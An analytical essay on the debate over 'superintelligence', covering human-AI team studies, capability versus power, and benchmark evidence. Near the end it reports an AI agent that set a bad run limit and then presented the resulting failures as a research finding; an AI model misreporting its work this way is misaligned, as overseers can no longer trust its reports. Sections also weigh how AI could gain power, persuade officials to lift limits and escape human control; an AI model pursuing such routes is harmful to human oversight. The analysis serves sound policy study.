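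People who use AI can perform better as AI improves, even if they no longer add anything to what the AI can do alone. Suppose an early AI scores 40 at some task, a person scores 70, and together they score 80. A later AI scores 90 alone and 88 with the person. Better AI has raised the combined score from 80 to 88, as Narayanan and Kapoor say it should, but the amount the person adds to the AI's score has fallen from 40 points to minus 2.

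Narayanan came close to accepting this in the debate. He told the Limitless Podcast that he expects AI to do a little better than people who don't use it, and to be "equal to humans operating with the help of AI". Taken literally, this means that the person adds nothing to what the AI can do alone. He presumably meant that AI will not outperform people who use it, but that would be true of any AI whose answers people can copy.

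### When a second opinion helps

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows that a perfectly rational team of a human and an AI is at least as accurate as either member alone. The team is strictly more accurate unless the AI's evidence includes all of the human's. So a person who is less accurate than the AI overall can still help if they have evidence the AI lacks.

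People combine evidence imperfectly. A doctor and an AI may both notice the same shadow on an X-ray, and the doctor may wrongly count the AI's opinion as independent evidence. People also have to decide when to overrule the AI. Suppose an AI gets 90 cases in 100 right, and a doctor changes 12 of its answers, correcting 4 mistakes but spoiling 8 right answers. The pair gets 86 right. If the doctor spoiled only 1 right answer instead of 8, the pair would get 93. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the person's contribution is the number of mistakes they correct minus the number they introduce. As the AI improves, the person has fewer mistakes to correct and could spoil more right answers.

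Chess seems to have gone through this change. In 1998, a year after losing to the computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a chess program. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. People still contributed then, for example by deciding which lines the programs should examine and which program to trust. Now the human partner adds almost nothing, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

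They attribute this to speed, which they consider irrelevant to most real work. When a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they say people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and stay in control of the whole. That may be right, but the concession still weakens their general argument. Few people have mastered an AI tool more thoroughly than chess players, and even they no longer add anything to its play, so whether people contribute has to be settled task by task.

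### What experiments have found

Most experiments on AI assistance compare people who have AI with people who don't, which measures only the AI's contribution. To measure the person's contribution, researchers must also test the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average), but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

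That second figure combines two situations that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) separates. On average, the combination scored 0.46 higher than people alone where people were better than the AI, but 0.54 lower than the AI alone where the AI was better. The second situation resembles superintelligence as Kokotajlo defines it.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers with 1,955 results, people with AI beat people without it by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.18 to 0.52.

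The results of individual experiments varied widely around this average. Combinations did better when people and AI each handled different parts of the work. This favours Narayanan and Kapoor, since knowing which parts to hand over is a large part of mastering a tool. But the experiments that divided the work this way may have differed in other ways that explain the better results. Vaccaro and colleagues also counted only peer-reviewed experiments, so their results predate the newest models.

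The table uses percentages, which are easier to picture than standard deviations. It covers three studies: an experiment that *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) takes from the 2024 analysis; a trial with doctors that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews; and a coding study by Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), reported in *CentaurEval*.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Person's contribution |
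|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judgement task, older AI | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |
| Diagnosing written cases, GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% | −16 points |
| Coding tasks chosen to need both | 18.9% | 0.7% | 31.1% | +30.4 points |

### Doctors

In the trial with GPT-4, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without the model. The doctors who had it scored about as well as those who didn't, and both groups scored far below the model alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists the explanations that Goh and colleagues proposed but didn't test in the trial, including poor prompts and doctors dismissing correct suggestions because they conflicted with a first impression.

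Newer models have helped doctors more than earlier ones did. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used cases based on questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. In a randomised study in April 2026, 101 doctors each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4, and two with anything they liked. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions beforehand, and the score penalised both harmful recommendations and omissions. AI improved the doctors' plans, but they still scored below those of leading models working alone.

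The doctors left out many good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4 as they had used it. So the doctors knew useful things that GPT-5.4 hadn't mentioned. But they exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average, and it might have mentioned some of those things in a longer conversation. Wu and colleagues also warn that general doctors may not see all the advice and follow-up that the score required as part of their job.

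Khosravi and Huo found the same order in older data on chest X-rays and melanoma. They reanalysed 8,723 clinicians' estimates of the probability that a patient had a disease. Each estimate was scored as one minus the squared error, so an estimate of 80 per cent when the disease was present scored 0.96. In all six settings, the model alone scored highest, followed by clinicians with AI and then clinicians without it. For chest X-rays, clinicians with AI scored between 0.014 and 0.025 below the model. This gap was slightly smaller when they had the patient's history. The theory predicts this if the history contained information the model lacked, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

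These studies may underestimate what doctors add in a hospital. When a doctor and an AI read the same written case, the case leaves out most of what only the doctor might know, such as how the patient looked or whether they seemed likely to take the tablets. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that much of the knowledge in organisations is tacit, and that nobody has written it down in a form AI can learn from. Where this is true, people have evidence that the AI lacks, and their contribution could be positive, though it could shrink if someone gave the AI a camera and access to the records.

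People can clearly improve on AI when their answers are combined with its answers by a method that doesn't rely on one doctor's judgement. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because doctors and models made different mistakes. This is the best evidence in medicine for Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison, but the doctors helped by supplying independent opinions rather than by mastering AI as a tool.

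### Programmers

The coding study has a large positive result partly because of how Luo and colleagues chose the tasks. They wanted problems that needed both a person and an AI, so they rejected any type of problem that their standard AI agent solved more than 5 per cent of the time or another leading model solved more than 10 per cent. They made the problems hard for AI by using vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code. Forty-five students and recent graduates each tried two problems alone and two with a coding assistant, and had an hour for each.

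The study shows that people can add a great deal, but it doesn't show how often they do, because it excluded problems AI can solve alone. The models dated from July 2025, and Luo and colleagues point out that whether a task needs a person depends on the model. Some of these tasks will stop needing one as agents improve. The AI was still useful on problems it almost never solved alone. About half of the participants said they switched to a fundamentally different approach that the AI suggested.

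People clearly still contributed to ordinary work in late 2025. Khosravi and Huo cite an Anthropic report from that December in which employees said they used the company's Claude models frequently but could fully delegate only 0 to 20 per cent of their work. "People with AI" was therefore the more informative comparison for describing AI at that time. But Kokotajlo's definition concerns a future system. If people contribute only because today's AI fails at part of a job, their contribution can't be evidence about an AI that can do the whole job.

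### Another AI as the second opinion

Even when a person improves an AI's answers, another AI might be able to do the same if the benefit comes from a second opinion that contains different mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested teams in which one model reviewed or combined the answers of others. On average, models did better when a different model checked their work than when they checked it themselves, though the gains depended on a strong model making the final review. A fair test of what a person adds should therefore compare the human-AI pair with the best available team of AIs, because a comparison with a single model may overstate the person's usefulness.

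AIs also use ordinary tools. In the same study, clinical systems that look up medical references before answering outperformed general models. An AI that can search the literature and merge the advice of three other AIs is doing some of what Narayanan and Kapoor think makes human intelligence special. Anyone who counts tools as part of a human's ability should do the same for an AI.

In the debate, Kokotajlo told the Limitless Podcast that a system meeting his definition is an agent and "not just a tool", because his list of relevant tasks includes operating autonomously. The telescope seemed an obvious part of the astronomers' ability because it does nothing by itself. If it chose what to observe, analysed the pictures and wrote the papers, we would want to compare it with astronomers, even if some of them still used it.

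Narayanan answered that letting AI systems operate unsupervised is a choice. This moves the dispute to who grants AI its authority but does not change the comparison of abilities, since someone without a driving licence may still be able to drive. But meeting Kokotajlo's definition would not by itself prevent people from using a superintelligence as a tool, because an agent that can act alone can also take instructions, as a good surgeon does from a hospital.

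The comparison also depends on how many AIs each person has. Experiments usually pair one person with one assistant on one case. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 copies of a diagnostic AI, and each copy handles as many cases a day as one doctor can review. A single doctor could then check only one case in 1,000, so even a doctor who greatly improved every diagnosis they checked would hardly change the hospital's average accuracy.

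### Goals and responsibility

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their work specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. On the Limitless Podcast, Narayanan gave the example of software engineers who spend most of their time talking to clients about what they need. An AI might surpass any engineer in the skill of working out what a client needs. But deciding what to want is not a skill in the same sense, because the software is for the client, and an AI cannot replace the client by having better taste.

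Responsibility doesn't depend on who performs better, either. Narayanan mentioned a chatbot that gave an Air Canada customer wrong information. A Canadian court held the airline responsible. Wu and colleagues note that AI developers expect doctors to review every output and take responsibility for it, even though the researchers' study found that doctors with AI scored lower than leading models alone. Patients may reasonably want a doctor who is accountable for mistakes, even if an AI would make fewer.

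These roles are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't make the pair more capable than the AI. Choosing what kind of house to build doesn't make a client an architect. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is no more intelligent than people with AI holds only if people improve the work itself, and they don't do that by giving the order or accepting the blame.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against having a person approve every decision. They write that such a system usually either turns the person into a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer methods such as audits and monitoring, in which people look for failures across many cases and step in when needed. Experiments on single cases don't measure how much people add through this kind of oversight, but they do measure how much performance is lost when a clinician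 has the last word on each patient. In Khosravi and Huo's melanoma data, clinicians with AI support scored about 0.02 below the model alone on a scale from 0 to 1. A hospital might accept that difference in order to have someone answer for the diagnosis.

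## Whether power should replace intelligence as the thing discussed

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor propose that the debate drop the words "intelligence" and "superintelligence" and discuss capability and power separately. A hospital that gives a doctor the last word over a more accurate AI, for example, is separating the AI's skill at diagnosis from its authority to decide. The distinction is still central to how they present their case, and Narayanan's October 2026 interview on The Ezra Klein Show is titled *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

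### What belongs to the system and what people give it

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published on AI Snake Oil in May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor defined capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly and called it an intrinsic property of an AI system. Power depends on how people design the system's environment. Two hospitals could run identical copies of an AI and give them very different amounts of power. For example, one might let its copy order drugs while the other lets its copy only write suggestions.

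Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the confusion is a definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. It begins with proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, which are capabilities. It goes on to taking actions on the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments, which they class as power because people have to allow an AI to do them. Ordering materials takes both capability and power, since it requires skill in choosing them and an account to pay with, but the distinction makes it easy to separate the two parts.

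They also point out that whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on people. They think society never should, so no AI, however capable, could do the whole job. This raises an ambiguity in Kokotajlo's definition, which counts operating autonomously as one of the relevant tasks. That could mean that the AI would do well if someone let it work unsupervised, or that someone has let it. Only the first reading makes sense, because on the second a company could stop its AI from being a superintelligence by disconnecting it from the internet.

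### Two steps, and a point before both

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the danger in two steps. Rising capability leads to power, and power leads to a loss of human control. They want to intervene at the first step. They say that people who worry about superintelligence have given up on doing so and try to prevent the second step through alignment, which means training AI systems to have the goals and values their developers intend.

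This description doesn't fit Kokotajlo well. He told the Limitless Podcast that a civilisation that has to rely on alignment has already made a serious mistake. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article in Asterisk, both camps say that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They also agree that no current AI should have autonomous control over data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. The forecasters add only that handing over important responsibilities might make sense in future, once there is rigorous evidence that the systems are safe. So they support intervening at the first step, but doubt people will do it.

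Kokotajlo would prefer to intervene before either step by preventing companies from building superintelligence until the world is better prepared. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They argue that nobody can enforce limits on who builds powerful AI, because the knowledge is widespread and the costs keep falling, and that trying to enforce them would concentrate control in a few companies.

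Whoever is right about enforcement, anyone who wants development to stop at a certain level of capability has to say which level. They can't define that level by the system's power, because they want to stop before anyone gives the system power. Kokotajlo therefore needs something like the task-based definition much more than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

### The lobbying argument

When a host of the Limitless Podcast asked Kokotajlo about the distinction between capability and power, Kokotajlo agreed that they are "separable in principle". He expects them to arrive together in practice, mainly because of how governments will respond. Suppose a company automates its own research and ends up with superintelligent systems. It has every reason to use something so valuable, and it can tell the government that China is building the same thing and will let it transform industry and build up the military.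 A government that believes this will cut regulations, create special economic zones and let the AI run factories, so power will follow shortly after capability.

Human lobbyists could do all of this, so Kokotajlo's argument doesn't require an AI that schemes or escapes. He adds that the AIs' own skill at lobbying "certainly can't hurt", but his argument doesn't depend on it. He calls his claim a prediction about social dynamics, not about the technology.

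Narayanan and Kapoor reject the appeal to China for two reasons. In AI Snake Oil, they write that AI capabilities spread quickly between countries, so being first brings no lasting advantage, and that countries gain more from using AI well throughout the economy. In the Knight essay, they argue that careless use of AI mostly harms the country that allows it, as accidents at nuclear power stations do. Countries did not race to develop nuclear power the way they raced to build nuclear weapons.

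Bad arguments can still persuade governments. A Chinese company a few months behind makes the lobbyist's warning sound more urgent. And if the country that adopts AI fastest gains the most, a lobbyist could cite that as a reason to remove restrictions, even though Narayanan and Kapoor want adoption to be safe as well as productive. They also exclude military AI from their essay, saying it needs a separate analysis. Alexander objects in his reply for the AI Futures Project that competition with China is largely military, and that armed forces depend on the same AI companies as everyone else. The essay therefore omits the setting in which governments may find it hardest to refuse a lobbyist.

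### "A choice"

Narayanan accepts that the AI companies will lobby for powers incompatible with democracy, but he doubts that they will get them. He told the Limitless Podcast that Americans are more apprehensive than excited about AI, so he expects that opponents could mobilise enough public backlash to stop the companies. He also thinks that the decision belongs to schools, banks, hospitals, law firms and government agencies rather than to the AI companies. Each will choose whether to keep AI under supervision or hand over large amounts of power for what he expects to be small gains in efficiency. When Kokotajlo compared AI to a fast-growing population of capable aliens, Narayanan answered that giving AI systems resources and letting them act unsupervised is "a choice", and that people will not make it.

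He also argued that the rapid transformation in *AI 2027* would require governments to intervene, just as stopping AI development would, because someone has to create the special economic zones and pay the subsidies. Kokotajlo partly agreed, saying that if the government resisted the lobbying, transforming the economy would take longer than a year and be much more gradual.

But Kokotajlo expects Narayanan's side to lose. He imagined Narayanan in 2028 writing opinion pieces against handing factories to superintelligences, while the president and other powerful people shout him down with warnings about China. Kokotajlo called this "a political fight that you're going to lose", and said that at that stage he would probably give up and spend time with his family. Narayanan replied that he would retire even earlier if national policy came to revolve around a race to AGI. Both think the choice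 can be lost, but they disagree about when that would happen and how likely it is.

Kokotajlo's forecast is about which choice governments and companies will make, so it's compatible with Narayanan's point that they could make another. Calling something a choice doesn't tell us what people will choose, but we can sometimes predict it. For example, we can predict that many drivers will choose to speed. Narayanan's point is stronger as advice, because someone who thinks the outcome is inevitable has no reason to resist it.

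It also matters who makes the choice. Alexander writes for the AI Futures Project that the important adopters in *AI 2027* are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. A hospital can decide what an AI does on its wards, but not what an AI company does with its own systems in its own data centres. A country that fears its rivals may feel that it has no choice, even if it has one in theory. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that people can keep meaningful agency alongside AI only if there is enough stability among competing actors, and they propose a global security architecture to maintain it.

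Political events since the debate give each side some support. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes Vice President JD Vance, who was unsure about a pause because China might not pause too. Kokotajlo predicted these reactions, and they came before anyone had a superintelligence to lobby for. In Narayanan's favor, Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts that Congress refused to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Trump then tried to impose the ban by executive order in December 2025, but by March 2026 he was accepting some regulation in response to public discontent. That looks like the backlash Narayanan was counting on, although the companies were asking for much less than control of the economy.

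### The claim without the word

The forecasters' claim that "companies will soon build superintelligence, and we may lose control of it" is easy to restate as three predictions in Narayanan and Kapoor's vocabulary.

| Prediction | Subject | Narayanan and Kapoor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Within about a decade, AI will do virtually every important cognitive task at least as well as the best humans, and do it faster and more cheaply | Capability | Very unlikely so soon |
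| Governments and companies will then quickly give this AI money, legal authority and control of factories | Politics | People can and should refuse |
| AI with that much power may act against human interests | Alignment | By then, people have already made the main mistakes |

None of them needs a ladder of species or a single scale of intelligence. The translation also improves the argument, because someone could accept the first prediction and reject the second. Let *C* mean that AI reaches the stated capability, *W* that it gains dangerous power, and *L* that people lose control of it. If people can lose control only by this route, then

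P(*L*) = P(*C*) × P(*W* given *C*) × P(*L* given *C* and *W*).

Suppose one person puts these three probabilities at 70, 80 and 50 per cent, which makes the chance of losing control 28 per cent. Another person agrees about the first and third but thinks governments will almost certainly hold firm, and so puts the second at 5 per cent. That lowers the chance to just under 2 per cent. The two people agree about the technology, but the first thinks the danger is sixteen times as great. The best argument for Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal is that the word "superintelligence" would hide the source of this disagreement.

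But anyone predicting how much power people will give AI first has to ask how capable it will be. Narayanan told the Limitless Podcast that most companies won't take huge safety risks for slight improvements in efficiency. Kokotajlo replied that in many fields the improvement would be massive. A bank might easily give up a 2 per cent gain to keep supervision in place, but it would find that much harder if its competitors were doubling their profits. So Narayanan's confidence that companies will be cautious depends partly on his view that AI will hit a ceiling not far above human performance.

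Alexander was therefore largely right to doubt how much depends on the definition, because Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss dangerously capable AI. He was less fair in saying that their vocabulary obscures the issue, since it takes more words but separates questions that the forecasters also have to answer. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly advises people discussing AGI to name the milestone that matters and explain why. She still thinks "superintelligence" is the simplest single term for AI far smarter than people in most or all ways. The word does little harm as an abbreviation for the first row of the table.

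The word "superintelligence" may do political harm, which is a reason to be careful with it even if it has a clear meaning. O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology leaders use the story of an inevitable, godlike AI to present themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe. Narayanan worries that *AI 2027* could encourage the arms race it warns about. Kokotajlo told him that this was his own greatest concern about the scenario, but that he had gambled on a warning doing more good than harm. But changing the vocabulary might not help much. According to Sinha, Trump first said that whoever wins AI wins, and only then substituted "super intelligence", so the race argument works with either term.

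"Power" has no single scale. Nobody can say whether a central banker is more powerful than a general without deciding which changes to the world matter most. If lacking a single scale made "intelligence" incoherent, it would make "power" incoherent too. We also have to say whose power we mean. The two-step chain is about the power of AI systems, while the lobbying argument is mainly about the power of the companies that own them. Amodei writes about humanity's power in *The Adolescence of Technology*, saying that we are about to receive an almost unimaginable amount of it. Kokotajlo distinguishes the danger that people lose control of AI from the danger that a few people control all of it. He told 80,000 Hours that if a handful of companies each ran a million copies of their best few AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything.

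Narayanan and Kapoor also still sometimes use the word "superintelligence". Their Knight essay warns against measures that could create "superintelligence in the sense of power", meaning AI with more autonomy, organisational ability and access to resources. Narayanan (2026) ended a July 2026 conference lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence".

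### Capabilities that bring power

Some skills are ways of gaining power. A good strategist finds allies and picks the right moment to act, and a persuasive speaker gets people to hand over money or authority. If an AI is very good at strategy and persuasion, the first step of the chain no longer depends only on what people would have decided without its influence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology guide says that many limits on an AI's power are external to the system. But such limits constrain an AI only if it can't get around them or persuade someone to lift them. For example, people make laws and hospital rules and can change them. Alexander expects AI companies to use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies into cutting red tape.

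The distinction between intelligence and power still holds, because being able to gain power is different from having it. An AI that made 10 per cent a month by trading would turn £1 million into almost £10 million in two years, but it would make nothing if nobody gave it an account. People decide whether to give an AI any power to begin with, and its skill affects how much more it gains. This is why Narayanan's red line, that AI should never own wealth, is sensible. It would work less well against an AI that could persuade its owner to spend the money as it directed.

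A lot depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They criticise earlier tests for asking too little of participants. In some, people only had to say whether they believed a claim, and in others they had to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do anyway. Neither kind of test shows that an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

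But lobbyists seldom ask officials to act against their own interests. They offer a minister new factories, a general better weapons and a president a victory over China, and leave the risks to everyone else. An AI could be no better than people at talking someone out of their savings but still excel at finding out what each official wants and arranging a deal that provides it. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could come true without protecting the choice they rely on.

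## What measurements say about a single scale and about the task-based definition

Test scores are relevant to the dispute because they can show whether AI systems fall on a single scale of ability, and how close today's systems are to beating the best humans at every important task. The two answers are largely independent. All AI systems could fall perfectly on one scale while people remained better than any of them at most tasks, and one AI could beat the best humans at every task even if no two abilities were correlated.

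### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, because the correlations between tests are all positive. They summarise it with a general factor, a single quantity that explains much of the variation in scores across many tests. Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, says in a footnote to his remark about Mozart and the tree shrew that the pattern exists in humans and that there is "potentially something sort of like it" in language models.

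A correlation of 1 between two tests means that a score on one exactly predicts the score on the other, and a correlation of 0 means that it doesn't help at all. Suppose people take *k* tests, and every pair of tests has the same positive correlation *r*. The best single summary of their scores, which statisticians call the first principal component, then explains this share of the variation:

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

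If five tests are uncorrelated, the first principal component explains 20 per cent of the variance in their scores, the same share that each test contributes. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, it explains 60 per cent. In humans, the first component typically explains 40 to 60 per cent, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

### Scores from hundreds of models

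Researchers have repeated Spearman's exercise with AI models instead of people, using benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule) instead of mental tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used the largest sample. Later analyses include *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

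| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| *Observational Scaling Laws* | 77 | A broad set | About 97% by three components |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half by one component |

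Epoch AI's figure is more impressive than it looks because it comes from many more benchmarks than Krakauer's. If twenty benchmarks were unrelated, one component would explain only about a twentieth of the variation. Most of the evidence favours Alexander's footnote. The exception is an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), in which it took three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) to explain 82 per cent of the variation, and the largest explained only 33 per cent.

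Epoch AI uses this agreement to put models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. Each model gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If *a* is 1 and the model is two units above the difficulty, it should score 88 per cent. Fitting all the numbers together lets researchers compare an old model with a new one even if the two have never taken the same useful test.

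A one-dimensional scale for AI models predicts their scores fairly well, but it doesn't settle every comparison. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On a version of the index that uses only software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164, so a programmer could reasonably call it the more capable model.

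The scale also lacks meaningful distances. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure shows how much more capable one system is than another. Suppose a model's chance of outscoring a rival on a maths test rises from 50 to 73 per cent and then to 88 per cent. These are equal steps on the kind of rating scale used in chess, but not necessarily in mathematical ability. The ladder of species needs distances as well as an order, so the index isn't enough to support it.

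### Why the scores rise together

Newer AI models are better at almost everything, so a general factor in their scores could mostly reflect release date. Similarly, if someone tested children aged five to fifteen on reading, arithmetic and sprinting, the older ones would do better at all three, and the resulting general factor would mostly be age. Krakauer therefore removed the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. The average correlation between the five benchmarks was then 0.71, and one component still explained 77 per cent of the variation, as the formula implies.

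He also found signs that the factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, one component explained 92 per cent of the variation in scores among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released after September 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length. The later group has four models with complete scores, far too few to establish a trend.

Release date is one of several shared causes. The companies train on much of the same internet text and try to do well on the same benchmarks. They also build larger models, which tend to be better at many things at once. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the three-factor study found a correlation of 0.70 between comprehension and the logarithm of a model's size.

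Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each separately. The data contain a small hint of the contingent world. The second-largest component, after the general one, distinguishes models that are good at acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced maths. These are mostly Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic has concentrated on agents that write code. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence, and the component is only borderline statistically significant.

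The forecasters' main argument holds in either world. A company could build an AI that beats the best humans at every task by improving a thousand unrelated skills, and the AI would be just as fast and as easy to copy as one with a single deep ability. The difference matters more for how quickly this could happen. In *AI 2027*, AIs first excel at programming and research and soon afterwards at nearly everything else. In the contingent world, an AI that was brilliant at research might remain poor at lobbying until it, or someone else, trained it to lobby. Chalmers's argument depends on a link between such abilities, the correlation between G and H, and its strength can't be measured from the scores of models trained to do everything.

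### Where people would go on the scale

A general factor among AIs also says nothing about how AIs compare with people. The invented scores below show why.

| | Competition maths | Online forms |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 65 | 20 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 30 |
| Model 4 | 95 | 40 |
| A person | 60 | 98 |

The correlation between the two tests across the four models is exactly 1, so a single number is enough to determine both of a model's scores. But no single number on that scale fits the person, who scores between models 1 and 2 on maths and far above model 4 on online forms. Adding 60 points to every model's forms score would put model 4 ahead of the person on both tests without changing the correlation.

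So AIs can have a strong general factor and yet be far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept every analysis in the first table and still deny that humans and machines share a scale. Researchers have to compare AI with people task by task to learn how close it is to meeting the task-based definition.

### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work than most benchmarks are. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that the index contains 240 real projects from the freelancing site Upwork, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. The AI passes if human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's.

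When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of projects successfully. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2.

Fable 5.2's score of 41.3 per cent is not far below what a second professional would get. If evaluators always had to pick a winner between two equally good freelancers, each would win half the time. Ties count as passes, so the second freelancer would score somewhat more than 50 per cent, not 100. Fable 5.2's failures may be worse than a professional's, though. The Center for AI Safety showed three pieces of work by the earlier Fable 5, none of which a client would have accepted as finished.

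The index also compares AI with hired freelancers, who aren't the best in the world at their jobs. Matching one of them is much easier than beating the best architect, the best animator and the best data analyst. A score of 100 per cent would therefore be strong evidence that AI could replace much freelance work, but it wouldn't show that AI had met Kokotajlo's definition.

The results for Fable 5 and its contemporaries were uneven and hard to predict from human experience. Models did no worse on projects that took people longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours, but failed at transcribing music and at testing a game by playing it, both of which a skilled person does quickly.

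### Research tasks and office work

OpenAI measures how often its agents complete the tasks that its own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the agents' success rate without help, on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The rate varied a lot between kinds of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

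These figures measure the length of a task by how long it would take a human, and don't compare the quality of an agent's work with a researcher's. The researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. If they hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will understate the improvement. It will overstate what agents can do in general if researchers keep back the tasks they expect agents to fail. In September OpenAI described its system as an automated research intern, meaning that it can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and judge the results, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on AIs that can do those parts too.

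Epoch AI ran a stricter test of models on its own staff's tasks, such as planning experiments and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models by the standards they would apply to an employee. The two best, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and Hong and colleagues say work of this quality would still go back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

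A good junior researcher might set the limit wrongly too, but would probably notice. The next month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own index. None met the standard of a competent employee at one organisation, which is well below that of the best humans. These results are the clearest evidence that no public model yet satisfies the task-based definition.

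### Security tests and open problems

At other tasks, AI is much closer to the best humans or already ahead of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Showing that it beats the best human hackers would require testing them on the same problems. In a real attack, defenders also respond, so success on a fixed set of problems may not carry over.

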